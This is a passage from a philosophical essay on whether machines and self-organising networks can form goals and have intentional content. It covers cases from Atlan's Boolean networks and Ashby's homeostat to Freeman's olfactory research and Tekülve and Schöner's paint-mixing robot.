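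Beni and Friston's answer is that real agents have temporal depth, which means that their models cover the future results of different actions. How fast the tea cools depends only on how much warmer than the room it is at that moment. Natural selection also operates on the organisms that exist now, without comparing what would happen under alternative policies. A woman who finds her tea too hot can compare what it will be like with and without cold milk. She can also take a careful sip to find out how hot it is, trading the risk of a burnt tongue against the information she gains. Beni and Friston express this as

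expected free energy = expected cost − expected information gain.

If a careful sip carries a risk of 1 and gives information worth 3, the total is 1 − 3 = −2. If a large gulp gives the same information but carries a risk of 5, the total is 2. The lower total is better, so she should sip. Her choice depends on what she believes now about the future, so no future event causes it.

This is a sensible way to separate planning from drifting towards an end, and it does not exclude machines. A chess program that works through possible replies before it moves literally has temporal depth. With other systems, it is harder to tell whether the plan is in the system or only in the scientist's model of it. Beni and Friston often write that such systems "look as if" they evaluate their options, and warn against reading the boundaries in these models as literal features of the world.

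They also suggest that intentionality might require temporal depth. Temporal depth is more convincing as a requirement for having goals than for aboutness in general, since someone can remember a beach without planning anything.

### Simulating and replicating

If a computer ran a perfect model of the woman and her tea, would it duplicate her mind or only simulate it? Wiese raises this question about consciousness, but his answer also bears on whether a program could have intentional states. He identifies four conditions that conscious organisms meet and ordinary computers don't, even when a computer performs the same calculations.

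First, an organism's calculations depend closely on its particular hardware. Copying the connection strengths from one brain into another wouldn't work, because no two brains have the same wiring, whereas a company can copy a language model onto many computers. Second, the organism's calculations use little energy. Third, the causal links between its physical parts match the links in the calculation. Fourth, the organism continues to exist partly because it performs these calculations. Wiese doesn't think that a conscious machine would have to meet the first two conditions. The fourth may also be too strict, since it would rule out conscious beings in a virtual world.

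He considers the third condition the most plausible. In an organism, the internal states interact directly with the states at its boundary. An ordinary computer keeps its memory separate from its processor, so the numbers that represent the woman's brain, her tongue and the tea are all stored in memory and can affect one another only through the processor. A surgeon could in principle remove a brain made of silicon chips and connect it to a different body. But no part of the computer is the simulated brain, so there is nothing to remove. An engineer could copy the program into a robot, but the original hardware would stay behind.

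A simulated game of chess is a real game of chess, but a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. Some philosophers reply that it does make the simulated people wet, so whether it counts as rain depends on whether one is inside or outside the simulation. Wiese thinks this reply fails for consciousness, because whether somebody is conscious can't depend on who is observing. He therefore asks whether the supposedly conscious thing could be moved into a body in our world. He admits that he has no decisive argument against the view that moving the software would be enough.

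The argument is weaker when applied to aboutness. On Dretske's account, what a state is about depends on what it indicates and how it came to control behaviour, and the causal route can be indirect, as it is for most people's beliefs about Antarctica. A processor is just one more link in that causal chain. If the greenhouse is simulated too, the program's states have no real warmth to be about. If an engineer connects the same program to a real sensor and a real vent, and it learns from the leaves, its states can acquire the function of indicating warmth without any change in the computer's architecture. Even for consciousness, the third condition would rule out only computers with a separate memory and processor, since Wiese allows that machines without this separation might meet it.

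His fourth condition is more relevant to intentionality because it concerns whose standard a mistake violates. A virtual animal that fails to find food may starve in its virtual world, but the computer keeps running. A robot that learned its limits from damage to its own motor would come closer to meeting the condition.

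## Simulated networks that form their own goals

A programmer can code hunger into a simulated animal, just as an engineer can set a temperature limit for a robot. The French biophysicist Henri Atlan wanted to know whether a network could form a goal that nobody had given it.

Atlan (1993), in *Projet et signification dans des réseaux d'automates*, argues that the instructions in an ordinary computer program have meaning only through what they contribute to the program's task. The programmer sets the task, so the meanings come from the programmer too. By this reasoning, if a machine produced its own task, its parts would have meanings that no person had given them. The argument doesn't cover aboutness that serves no task, but it gives builders something definite to attempt.

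### Weak and strong self-organisation

Atlan classifies self-organising networks by where their task comes from. In what he calls weak self-organisation, a person sets the task. For example, a general learning rule might adjust a network's connections using a limited number of handwritten As, until the network can recognise As that were not in the samples. Nobody lists the features of an A or programs the connections, and the same rule would work for B. But the builder decides that the network should read letters, and judges the rule by whether it does. The vent machine is self-organising only in this weak sense, because its designer decided that cooler leaves counted as success.

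In strong self-organisation, the task itself emerges as the machine develops. One of Atlan's examples is Soar, a problem-solving program by Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. An ordinary expert system stops when its knowledge runs out, but Soar always finds some answer, even a poor or partly random one, and stores it with the problem. Newell said that Soar constructs its own goals whenever it can't simply carry on. Soar is a doubtful example, though, because a user still supplies the problem. *A General Theory of Intelligence* distinguishes original goals, which somebody imposes on a system, from derivative ones, and Soar's goals seem to be derivative because they serve the user's problem.

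### Networks that sort strings of digits

Atlan's own example was not designed to solve a user's problem. In work published in 1986, he and his colleagues simulated networks of a few hundred elements, each either on (1) or off (0). Each element receives the states of two neighbours and sends its own state to two others. At each step it computes its new state from its two inputs by a fixed rule, such as "on if both inputs are on". Two inputs can take four combinations of values, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The group left out the two rules that always give the same answer and assigned the other 14 to the elements at random. The starting states were also random.

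After a few dozen steps, such a network usually settles into an attractor, in which the elements in some regions stay fixed at 0 or 1 while those in others repeat a cycle of states. Atlan (1999), in *Self-Organizing Networks*, points out that these stable structures emerge under a wide range of local rules.

The experimenters then forced a string of 0s and 1s onto one element in a stable region, one digit per step. The string made some of the stable elements start changing. More surprisingly, certain strings also made an oscillating element stop.

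A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose an element is on only when both its inputs are on. One input alternates 1, 0, 1, 0, and the other carries the string. The element is always off when the alternating input is 0, so it stays off throughout if the string has a 0 each time that input is 1. It therefore stops for any string of the form 0?0?0?, where a question mark stands for either digit. It stops for 010001 but not for 011001, whose third digit turns the element on.

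The patterns in Atlan's networks were longer. He gives 00?1?01?1?0 as a typical pattern, which repeats with random digits in the gaps. The four gaps allow 16 versions out of 2,048 possible strings of eleven binary digits, so a random string has one chance in 128 of fitting. The chance that three random strings in a row all fit is about one in two million. The element therefore separates a narrow class of strings, which nobody chose, from all the others. Atlan calls this pattern recognition by a criterion that the network itself generated.

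He doesn't claim that the network means anything by its behaviour. In his view, an observer who calls the network a recogniser is interpreting that behaviour by projecting the human experience of recognising things onto it. He uses "observer" as physicists do, to mean the conditions of observation and measurement rather than somebody's private impression. Still, an experimenter who watched a different oscillating element might have found a different class of strings, or none.

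The sorting also cannot be wrong, because whatever stops the element belongs to the class. The letter-reading network can mistake an H for an A because its builder wanted it to find As. Atlan removed the builder's task, which had set the only standard by which the network could be wrong.

On Millikan's account, a standard could come from whatever uses the result. The stopped element keeps sending its 0 to two neighbours, which change state in response. But whether the string had the pattern makes nothing better or worse for them, so their response doesn't give the 0 a content either.

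### How a result becomes a goal

Atlan thinks that these networks lack the ability to observe themselves. He argues that a network with that ability could produce a result without aiming at it and then adopt that result as a goal. He calls this intentional self-organisation and thinks that only humans have it fully, although animals related to humans have simpler forms.

His example is an ape that reshapes a bone and then digs a hole with it. Suppose the ape's brain passes through states A, B, C and D, where D corresponds to the finished bone. At first, each state causes only the next. But if the brain stores the whole series together with its effect, the sight of a hole may later recall D by association, and D brings back A, B and C. A brain that can observe its own states then has a procedure for making a digging tool. The memory of the hole, an effect of the series, now helps cause the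 series to happen again.

Atlan explains this reversal by saying that memory holds the beginning and end of a stored series at the same time. The order of events remains only as a label on each item, like page numbers in a book.

The ape's memory of the hole also gives it at least the beginning of a standard, which a marble in a bowl lacks. If the ground is frozen next time, the same steps won't produce a hole, and the result won't match the memory. This standard comes from the ape's own history, not from a designer.

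But replaying a series isn't the same as pursuing its end. If the bone snaps at step B, a simple replay goes on to C, whereas an ape that wanted a hole might pick up a stick instead. Associative memory networks can complete and correct imperfect patterns, so a brain thrown slightly off the series might fall back into it. But the bone would still be broken. To make the hole another way, the ape would also need to work out what other actions lead to.

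The trigger is odd too, because people usually plan for things they don't yet have, whereas this ape remembers how to make a hole when it sees one. Atlan allows that other stimuli could trigger recall of the series by association, as hunger might if digging once turned up roots.

Atlan admitted in 1993 that nobody knew how to make an artificial network observe itself, although he suspected that the reticular formation, a structure in the brainstem, lets the brain observe itself. He added a level at which the network also stores a record of its own act of storing procedures. He suggested that this level might model a person's awareness of being able to make plans in general.

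### Meaning as the length of a program

Even a network that remembered its procedures would lack people's ability to give new meanings to things they did not expect. Atlan tried to describe this ability mathematically, using a measure he developed with Moshe Koppel. The shortest description of a string of digits has two parts, a program and the data it works on. For example, doubling each digit of 011000101 produces 001111000000110011. The program, "double each digit", defines a class of strings, and the data specify one member.

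The usual measure of complexity adds the lengths of the two parts:

complexity = length of program + length of data.

A long random string has high complexity because it usually can't be shortened. But its program is only "print", and the rest is data. Atlan and Koppel count only the program and call its length the string's sophistication, which is close to zero for a random string. Atlan suggests that human brain activity may be sophisticated enough to treat its sophistication as infinite. Its structure would then keep changing as one looked at more of it, and no finite program could generate it.

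This separates structure from noise, but having structure is not the same as being about something. "Double each digit" is a rule about digits, and making it longer wouldn't make it about rain. A brain is finite, so the claim about infinity can only be an approximation. Atlan recognised this and presented the whole idea as a research project.

### The model of Louzoun and Atlan

Louzoun and Atlan (2007) offered a neural-network model of intentional action in *The emergence of goals in a self-organizing network*. Atlan's earlier networks had developed structures and functions that nobody programmed. According to a later chapter, *Emergence of Intentional Procedures in Self-Organizing Neural Networks* (2010), such modelling is meant to find out under what conditions a network could also set its own goals for intentional actions and achieve them by itself.

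Louzoun and Atlan call their model non-mentalist. People ordinarily explain an action by an earlier mental state, as when they say that the ape sharpens the bone because it intends to dig. A non-mentalist explanation mentions only physical states that cause other physical states. Atlan had defended this as a method in the 1993 paper. He thought scientists were as entitled to set consciousness aside to study matter as the philosopher Edmund Husserl was to set the physical world aside to study consciousness. He also recommended Spinoza, who held that mind and body are two aspects of one thing and that neither acts on the other.

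A non-mentalist model can therefore allow that intentions exist. On a view like Spinoza's, the ape's intention and its brain's recall of the procedure could be the same event described in two ways. On Atlan's account, though, conscious intention would be different, because consciousness would mostly be memory of what the brain had already done, and new plans would come from unconscious self-organisation. Leaving out mental terms doesn't show that a model has captured intention, since a description of a clock can leave them out too.

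### Who decides which results are satisfactory?

A network that treated every result as a goal would aim at everything it had ever done, including its mistakes. There has to be some way to select the satisfactory results, but Atlan doesn't specify one in his sketch of the ape. Anyone who adds a rule for this may be supplying the goal indirectly.

If the rule specifies that holes are satisfactory, the designer has chosen the goal. But a rule needn't specify any particular result. Suppose a network is equally likely to end up in state P or state Q, and adopts as its goal whichever it reaches twice first. It will have a goal after three runs at most. Half of all such networks will aim at P and half at Q, although they started out identical. The designer wrote the rule but didn't choose the goal, and can't predict which goal a given network will adopt.

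Although nobody programmed P, it isn't the network's own goal in the way that food is an animal's. P is arbitrary, since a coin toss could have selected it just as well, and the network gains nothing by reaching it.

*Towards Self-constructive Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a less arbitrary arrangement, in which an agent has both hardwired and learned goals. The hardwired goals are to keep certain internal variables within limits so that the agent survives. The learned goals are states that the agent has come to associate with reward. For example, an animal has to open its mouth to catch prey, so it learns the goal of restoring the jaw-muscle signal that its mouth is open, which makes sense because it serves a hardwired goal.

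A programmer normally supplies an artificial agent's hardwired goals. That alone needn't stop the agent from having goals of its own, since animals didn't choose to find food satisfying either. But, as with the reward learners, the program usually keeps running whether or not the agent meets those goals.

### The programmer's contribution

*Connectionism and the Intentionality of the Programmer* (Ressler, 2003) raises a related doubt about whether networks themselves bear content. A programmer who creates an artificial mind has her own intentional states, which play some part in producing it. Ressler asks people to rule out the programmer as the source of a network's apparent intentionality before they credit the network with it. He extends this requirement to self-organising networks, such as one that classifies smells, but he doesn't argue that artificial intelligence is impossible.

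Such networks can learn by competition. Suppose two sensors measure how sulphurous and how sweet a smell is, each from 0 to 1. Unit A starts with the weights (0.2, 0.8) and unit B with (0.7, 0.3). A rotten egg gives the reading (0.9, 0.1), which is closer to B's weights, so B wins and moves halfway towards the reading, to (0.8, 0.2). Vanilla gives (0.1, 0.9), so A wins and moves to (0.15, 0.85). As this continues, B comes to respond to sulphurous smells and A to sweet ones, although nobody told the network which smell belongs in which group.

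The programmer still shaped much of the result. She chose the two sensors and the number of units. With a third unit, the network might have separated eggs from boiled cabbage. She also interprets B's win as "rotten", though it means only that a pair of numbers was closer to B's weights than to A's.

Some of these contributions don't count against the network. Evolution determined which receptors a dog has in its nose, but the sense of smell is still the dog's own. The label "rotten" is a bigger problem because the network doesn't use it. The case for saying that B's response has content would be stronger if the response had a function, as the firing in the vent machine does.

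Ressler's objection mostly doesn't apply to Atlan's random networks, because their rules and starting states were assigned at random, so the programmer can't have put the sorting criterion there. But the stopped element has no content that could be false. Ruling out the programmer's intentionality removes one explanation of the apparent aboutness, but an observer's interpretation can explain it equally well.

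### Agents that choose or discover goals

Some robots already choose their own targets when they practise a skill. *Where do goals come from?* (2014) has a more ambitious aim, an agent that learns its own goals without anyone telling it what to do. The paper treats a goal as an aspect of the world selected as relevant, together with a desired value for it. If an engineer has told a robot that height matters, and the robot decides to lift a cup 30 centimetres today and 40 tomorrow, it has chosen only the value. To form the whole goal, it would have to discover for itself that the height of cups mattered. Veloz (2021), in *Goals as Emergent Autopoietic Processes*, similarly argues that optimisation suits the pursuit of an existing goal, whereas the appearance of a new one is more like self-organisation.

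*Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) describes a counterpart to the self-observation that Atlan was missing. Its agents initially follow rules and have no goals. An agent may discover that its behaviour could be explained as if it had a goal, but it becomes goal-directed only if it then adopts that goal.

Suppose a robot follows the rule "when the battery is low, move towards the light", and its charger stands under a lamp. Looking over its past behaviour, it could conclude that it was trying to get charged or that it was trying to reach the light. Both conclusions fit its behaviour, so observing itself gives the robot no more definite answer than an outside observer would get. But if somebody moves the lamp, a robot that has adopted charging as its goal will look for the charger in the dark, while one that has adopted light will stay under the lamp until its battery runs out.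 Adopting a goal therefore makes the robot's later behaviour less ambiguous. This seems to me a more promising source of content than sorting, because the robot can now fail by a standard that affects what it does next.

Other researchers have let goals evolve. Watson (2005), in *The elementary nature of purposive behavior*, used artificial life to look for purposiveness and intentionality emerging, and claims that very small evolved networks can display intrinsic intentionality. Albantakis (2017) gives a reason for caution in *A Tale of Two Animats*, which compares two simulated creatures with small networks for brains that evolved in the same simple environment and became equally fit. Signals pass in a single direction through one network, while some elements of the other act on one another in loops. She concludes that only the second contains a causally autonomous entity, meaning a set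 of elements that constrain one another beyond the influence of their surroundings. She argues that judging whether goals mean anything to a system requires looking at what the system is as well as what it does.

Dennett would presumably see no difference between the two creatures, since they do equally well. Albantakis's condition can't be enough for content. Atlan's Boolean networks must also contain loops, because a network without loops can't keep oscillating by itself, but they can't be wrong about a string. We may be able to use her condition to tell whether there is a single system that could have a goal, but not whether it has one.

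Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, would settle such questions by experiment. They want calling an evolved or engineered system goal-directed, whatever it is made of, to be a testable claim that leads to the discovery of new capabilities. By that standard, it matters that Albantakis's two creatures were equally fit in the environment where they evolved. An experimenter could put both in an altered environment and see whether the one with loops more often finds new ways to succeed. If it never does, the loops may still make it a more unified system, but they are no reason to say that it alone has goals.

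## What robots and self-adapting devices have shown

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, ran experiments of this kind in the 1940s on a machine he called the homeostat. He changed its circumstances and watched whether it found a new way to keep working. Later builders did the same with real and simulated robots and with more unusual devices.

In *Autonomy and adaptiveness*, Gaveau, Rockland and Mitter (1994) set a high standard for such machines. To be autonomous, a system must maintain itself without outside help, set its own goals and determine which stimuli are relevant. They take organisms as their models, including a nematode worm with only about three hundred neurons. They also argue that a theory of these systems must describe them from the system's side as well as from an observer's. For a machine, that means finding out how much of what an observer sees in it came from its builders.

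### Ashby's homeostat

The homeostat consisted of four connected units. Each had a magnet with a needle that swung from side to side, and the needle's position determined the current it sent to the other three units and back to its own. The currents ran through coils that moved the magnets, so every needle affected all four. In each unit, a switch with 25 positions set how strongly the current acted and in which direction. Ashby took the settings from a table of random numbers. *Ashby Design for a Brain*, Strix Research's web summary of Ashby's 1952 book, gives the number of possible combinations for the four switches as 390,625 (25⁴).

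While a needle stayed near the middle, its switch did nothing. If the needle strayed too far, the switch moved to the next position every few seconds until the needle came back. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat*, the machine came to rest only when it had found a behaviour that kept the critical variable within limits. Ashby called such a system ultrastable.

A single unit is enough to show the principle. Suppose the needle's distance from the middle, x, changes each second by

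a × s × x,

where a is the switch setting and s is 1, or −1 if the experimenter has reversed a wire. With a = −0.5 and s = 1, the distance halves each second, from 4 to 2 to 1. If the experimenter reverses the wire when x is 4, the distance grows to 6, 9 and 13.5. With the limit at 10, the switch now moves. The next setting might be −0.2, which also makes x grow, so the switch moves again. If it then reaches 0.5, the distance halves each second as before.

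Ashby reversed connections on the real machine and it recovered. He also joined two of the magnets with a glass fibre, forcing them to move together, and the machine found settings that worked under this restriction too. Strix Research emphasises this result because the machine adapted to a restriction that its designer had never specified.

The new setting counts as an internal connection, but it is hard to say that it is about the reversed wire. A setting of 0.3 would also have worked, and a unit whose wire had always been reversed could have started at 0.5 by luck. The setting has a function in the historical sense, because the machine kept it for steadying the needle. But hearts have functions too, and a heartbeat isn't about anything. A setting that fails to steady the needle isn't false. The unit also keeps no record of what worked before, so if the experimenter restores the wire, the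 search starts again, even though −0.5 worked a minute earlier.

Ashby chose the homeostat's limits, and a needle at the end of its range did the machine no harm. Gaveau and colleagues say that ordinary feedback-controlled networks cannot modify their rules or their criteria for success. The homeostat could change its rules but not its criteria, and Ashby used this to train it. He pushed the first magnet, and if the second moved in the wrong direction, he "punished" the machine by forcing the third to its limit. The switches moved until the second magnet responded as he wished. The machine had learned something, but Ashby had decided which response was right.

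The method is also slow. If each variable independently has an even chance of being stable at a random setting, the chance that four are stable together is 1 in 16. For twenty variables it is about one in a million, and a machine trying one combination a second would take twelve days on average. A brain can't work by random search over all its connections at once, and Ashby later looked for ways to let parts of a system adapt separately.

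### A robot with swapped light sensors

Ashby also speculated about a homeostat on wheels, with its critical states "set so that it seeks situations of high illumination". In *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, Battle (2015) reports simulations showing that the classic design can keep a robot within range of a lamp. Battle also explored a physical version that could turn as well as move in two directions. But as Ashby's phrase implies, somebody still has to link the critical states to light.

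Ezequiel Di Paolo moved the limits inside the robot's network. His model, published in 2000, drew on research with people whose vision had been flipped left to right. They blundered about at first and gradually learned to cope. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes* (2010), which builds on his model, describes it as a minimal replication of such an experiment by the psychologist J. G. Taylor.

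The simulated robot had a light sensor on each side and two wheels. In the simplest such robot, the left sensor drives the right wheel, so a lamp on the left speeds up the right wheel and the robot steers left, towards the lamp. Swapping the sensors makes it steer away. Di Paolo put a small neural network between the sensors and the wheels. In lecture slides, Di Paolo (2006) explains that the essential variables, the counterpart of Ashby's needles, were the activities of the individual neurons. A neuron's connections kept their strengths while its activity stayed within its range, and started to change when the activity left that range.

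Di Paolo produced the networks by artificial evolution, selecting those that approached lights and kept their neurons within range. None had encountered swapped sensors during this process. After the swap, a robot first drove away from the lights. The unfamiliar signals pushed some neurons out of range, connections changed, and in time the robot approached lights again while its neurons stabilised.

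The recovery is striking because neither Di Paolo nor the selection process had prepared the robot for that disturbance. But the neurons responded to their own activity, and no part of the network registered that the robot was getting further from the lamp. If a swap left every neuron within range, the robot would keep driving away. Staying within range doesn't require light either. Selection linked stable activity to approaching light because Di Paolo had rewarded both, and if he had rewarded flight from light instead, the same mechanism would presumably have restored flight. The robot's internal standard therefore applies to its neurons' activity and not to reaching the lamp, which matters to the experimenter.

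A defender of the robot can point out that its behaviour helps to preserve itself. Approaching the light keeps the neurons within range, so their connections stay the same and the robot keeps approaching the light. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks whether habits might have identities distinct from the organism's. If so, losing the light would be bad for the habit, even though it doesn't harm the robot's body. Something without a metabolism would then have the standard that enactivists require. That standard is weaker than hunger, because a robot that loses one habit can acquire another, whereas an animal that starves dies.

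### Devices that grew their own sensors

Ashby and Di Paolo both decided in advance what could affect their machines. Bird, Layzell and colleagues, in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003), use Peter Cariani's classification to show how much this matters. In this classification, the simplest robots have fixed responses. Learning robots can change how their sensors affect their movements, but they can't add sensors. For example, a standard Khepera, a small research robot, has eight infrared sensors and eight light sensors, so it can't learn to hear. The most adaptive devices can alter their own physical structure and so create new ways of sensing or acting.

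The British cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated a device of that kind in 1958. He placed small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and connected them to a limited supply of current. Threads of metallic iron tend to form where the current is strongest. A thread conducts better than the solution around it, so it draws more current the next time. A thread that carries no current dissolves back into the solution. Because the supply was limited, a thread that drew more current left less for the others.

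No part of the dish was designed to detect sound. Pask played sounds to it and supplied more current when its electrical activity changed in response. By his account, after about half a day it could distinguish a tone of roughly 50 cycles per second from one of roughly 100. The "ear" was a gap in a thread, where fine fibres vibrated with the sound. The evidence is mainly Pask's own short descriptions, in which he says little about how often the device succeeded.

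If the result is right, the dish comes closer than the homeostat to meeting Dretske's requirements. The fibres responded to a tone, and they survived because their response brought them current, without which threads dissolve. Pask decided that sound would bring current, but a dog trainer also decides that a whistle will bring food, and the dog's response is still its own. The greater weakness is that nothing in the dish used the fibres' response. The response could mean that there is a 50-cycle tone or that more current is coming, and no later behaviour would be appropriate to one but not the other.

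Layzell's evolved radio came from an attempt to evolve circuits that oscillated at a chosen frequency without capacitors, the components that normally provide the timing. A computer program varied about 1,500 switches on a circuit board, tested the resulting circuits and bred from the best. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, with the copper tracks on the board acting as an aerial. The program measured each circuit's output for two thousandths of a second, and the signals were steady enough over that time to score well.

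Nobody had designed or wanted a radio receiver. Layzell chose what counted as success, but not what the circuits would respond to. The aerial was there because it improved the circuit's score, so it had a selected function, which it would fail to perform if someone turned off the computers. That failure still wouldn't be a false report that a computer was on, because the circuit didn't use the signal to deal with computers.

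A later project, inspired partly by Pask, shows the observer's role clearly. *Acoustically-coupled neural network that learns about its environment* describes a set of sound-making devices spread around a room, whose joint behaviour changes as people move about. The project's description suggests that the whole group might be called a "people sensor", although no single device can sense people. Visitors who inspect the recorded history in another room can learn from it who was there, but the devices only react to sound.

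### Freeman's rabbits

Walter Freeman started with animals, which do use what they sense. He and his colleagues placed an eight-by-eight grid of electrodes on the rabbit olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that receives signals from the nose. They trained thirsty rabbits to expect water after certain smells. With each sniff, a burst of rapid oscillation spread across the whole bulb. The wave had the same shape at every electrode but was stronger at some than at others, so the group could draw each burst as a contour map of its strength.

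A rabbit that had learned to recognise the smell of sawdust produced a characteristic map when it sniffed sawdust. It then learned the smell of banana, which produced a different map. When the experimenters presented sawdust again, the map differed from the original, although the sawdust hadn't changed.

In Freeman's explanation, a sniff excites a few of the bulb's many input cells, and which ones it excites varies because the air swirls. If the smell comes with a reward, connections between the excited cells grow stronger. After enough sniffs, these cells form an assembly, and exciting any part of it excites the rest. A small input can then tip the entire bulb from irregular background activity into an attractor, which is the pattern on the contour map. The rest of the brain receives this pattern, not a copy of the stimulus. Learning a new smell adds an attractor and shifts the others.

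The animal's needs affect this process in two ways. Only smells that matter to the animal strengthen the connections, and when it is hungry or thirsty, it sniffs in search of something, which prepares the sensory areas for what it may find. On this theory, the pattern reflects what the smell means to that particular rabbit.

The recordings are good evidence that a rabbit's history shapes its response. They fit the proposal well, because learning one smell changed the response even to another that the rabbit already knew. They are weaker evidence for Freeman's conclusion that the patterns aren't representations of smells. A library may renumber its old books when new ones arrive, and each new number still refers to the same book as long as the catalogue changes too. Similarly, if the rabbit still treats sawdust as sawdust, the new pattern may be a new code for the same smell. To find out,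 we would need to know how the rest of the brain uses the pattern, which the electrodes on the bulb didn't record.

### From the olfactory bulb to a rover

Freeman built mathematical models of these dynamics, called K sets after the chemist Aharon Katchalsky. The lowest level, K0, describes a single population of neurons, and KI couples populations of the same type. KII joins excitatory and inhibitory populations, so that each rise in activity causes a fall and the activity oscillates. KIII links several of these oscillators with delays between them, as in the olfactory system, and can produce the irregular background activity and the learned patterns. Freeman and Robert Kozma then combined several KIII sets into KIV, a simplified model of the vertebrate forebrain. It has parts for sensing the outside world, internal needs and navigation, and their joint activity selects the next action.

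Kozma's 2008 review *Intentional systems* covers the theory and its use in robots. At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Kozma, Freeman and laboratory engineers tried this kind of control on a small planetary rover in an indoor test area. The network received signals from a camera and from sensors for orientation and acceleration. It learned by strengthening connections between populations that were active together, under the influence of a reinforcement signal. The rover moved towards a goal while avoiding obstacles.

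Ordinary navigation software can also guide a rover to its goal, so the rover's success is weak evidence that Freeman's mechanism gave it intentional states. A more informative test would adapt the sawdust experiment by making rocks harmless and checking whether the rover's internal pattern for a rock changed and led it to take different routes. If so, the pattern would at least reflect what rocks meant for its driving. But the engineers set the destination and decided what the reinforcement signal would reward, and the rover lost nothing by stopping short of the goal. The rover test therefore left out the part of Freeman's theory that concerns the animal's own needs.

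### A robot with beliefs about paint

Tekülve and Schöner (2024), in *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent*, made the most systematic attempt to build intentional states one kind at a time. Their robot is a simulated vehicle with an arm and a camera. It faces a row of coloured blocks, of which the tall ones are buckets of paint and the small ones are canvases. Putting paint of one colour on a canvas of another produces a third colour according to fixed, arbitrary rules.

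The categories come from Searle, who distinguished two directions of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. The robot has three kinds of state for each direction.

| State | Direction of fit | What it is in the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | State to world | Activity that marks the colour, height and place of the block the robot is attending to |
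| Memory | State to world | A trace of earlier activity, which a cue can revive |
| Belief | State to world | An active node linked to a paint colour, a canvas colour and a resulting colour |
| Intention in action | World to state | Activity that is driving a movement or a search now |
| Prior intention | World to state | A planned step that waits for its precondition |
| Desire | World to state | A fixed value for the colour the robot is to produce |

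The common element is a peak of activity that sustains itself. Nearby points in a field of simulated neurons excite one another and inhibit points further away, so activity gathers in one place. In a colour field, the place stands for a hue. A single node with a sharp threshold shows how such activity holds on. Let its activation u change at the rate

du/dt = −u − 5 + s + w × f,

where s is the input, w is the strength with which the node excites itself, and f is 1 when u is above 0 and otherwise 0. With w = 4 and an input of 3, a node that starts off settles at −2 and stays off. If the input rises to 6, the node switches on and settles at 5. When the input drops back to 3, the node stays on, at 2. The same input now goes with a different state because of what happened before. If w is 6, the node stays on even when the input falls to 0, and can serve as a short-term memory.

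This persistence allows a simple kind of error. Tekülve and Schöner say a perception may be "in error" when its peak remains stable even though its content no longer fits the world. The mismatch may eventually make the peak collapse, and a separate process can also detect the change.

Each intention includes a prediction of what the robot will sense when it has succeeded. When the sensor input matches the prediction, a node for the condition of satisfaction switches on and ends the intention. Another node signals failure if it detects a mismatch or if success hasn't come. In one run, the robot needed a yellow bucket and had seen four objects, two of them yellow and two of them tall. The cues "yellow" and "tall" each partly revived two memories, but only the memory of the yellow bucket received activation from both, so the robot selected its location and drove there.

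In a longer run, the robot collected its paint but had no suitable canvas in memory. The failure signal came on after about 22 seconds, and the robot began to explore. The first object of the right colour was a bucket, so the robot rejected it and kept exploring until it found a canvas. At the end of another run, the robot sprayed a blue canvas, which turned purple. The new colour matched the desired one, and the whole chain of intentions switched off.

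The robot in *Autonomously learning beliefs is facilitated by a neural dynamic network driving an intentional agent* (Schöner and Tekülve, 2019) learns its colour rules from single trials. In one run, it had already learned that purple paint on a purple canvas gives yellow. This belief became active when the robot picked up purple paint, then switched off when it began to spray a blue canvas, because the belief no longer fitted. The canvas turned yellow. No existing belief matched all three colours, so an unused node became linked to purple paint, blue canvas and yellow result. Later, a desire for yellow could activate either belief, and by chance it activated the first.

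The experimenters then changed a rule. The robot acted on a belief that predicted blue, but the canvas turned cyan. The failure signal briefly suppressed all the beliefs, and a new node encoded the new rule. Unlike the light-and-warmth unit, the robot has one state for the prediction and another for the mismatch, and the mismatch changes what the robot does.

The correction is only partial because, according to the published learning equation, a connection changes only while its belief node is active. The rejected node keeps its old links, so the next desire for blue could reactivate the belief that has just failed. A person who has seen the paint turn cyan would normally stop believing that it turns blue, but the robot seems to keep both beliefs and has to find out again which one fails.

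What the states are about also depends heavily on the builders. In his slides *Toward a DFT architecture of intentional agents*, Schöner says that the peaks determine a state's content, while the neural population's place in the network determines whether the state is, for example, a memory or a desire. The 2024 paper adds that the wiring from the sensors determines what a field's dimension means. This is a causal theory of content, and it has the usual problem with swapped causes. If somebody swaps the red and blue signals from the camera, the robot's colour rules will fail one after another, and it will learn new ones. If its desire is then set to "blue", it may paint a canvas red, register a match and stop, and only the builders would say that it produced the wrong colour.

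Nothing that happens to the robot depends on the canvas's colour, so only the builders' labels give a reason to call the red canvas a mistake rather than say that the state now means red. If only blue canvases charged the robot's battery, the swap would leave the battery flat, and that would be a reason independent of the labels. As it is, the desire is a number that the builders entered. They say that the robot's goals are "entirely trivial and static" and that desire is the least developed part of the model. They also wired the eight colour concepts by hand and specified that a painting rule has three parts. The published evidence consists of example runs, without success rates, and the 2019 paper says it is too early to measure the learning quantitatively. The runs do show that internal connections can take part in detecting an error and acting on it.

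### Tani's robots and what they predict

The roboticist Jun Tani avoids labelling the parts of a network in advance. In *From Biological to Synthetic Neurorobotics Approaches to Understanding the Structure Essential to Consciousness*, White and Tani (2017) recall his complaint that robots with mere reflexes are like steel balls in a pinball machine. In his view, they lack the subjectivity that would direct their intentionality towards the world. He thinks a robot can develop this subjectivity gradually, by learning from its own movements to predict what it will sense. Because each robot moves through the world differently, each acquires its own model. His proposal is a robot version of the reply that Searle rejected, with learning added.

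In an experiment Tani published in 1998, a mobile robot with a camera travelled around a walled area and learned to predict which landmarks it would meet. Its behaviour alternated between steady periods, when its predictions matched its sensory input, and unsteady ones, when they did not and the network had to reorganise. Tani connected the unsteady periods with self-awareness, since people tend to notice their expectations when these fail. The robot's network did register the mismatch, as a weather service's computer does when its forecasts are wrong, but linking this to self-awareness is an interpretation.

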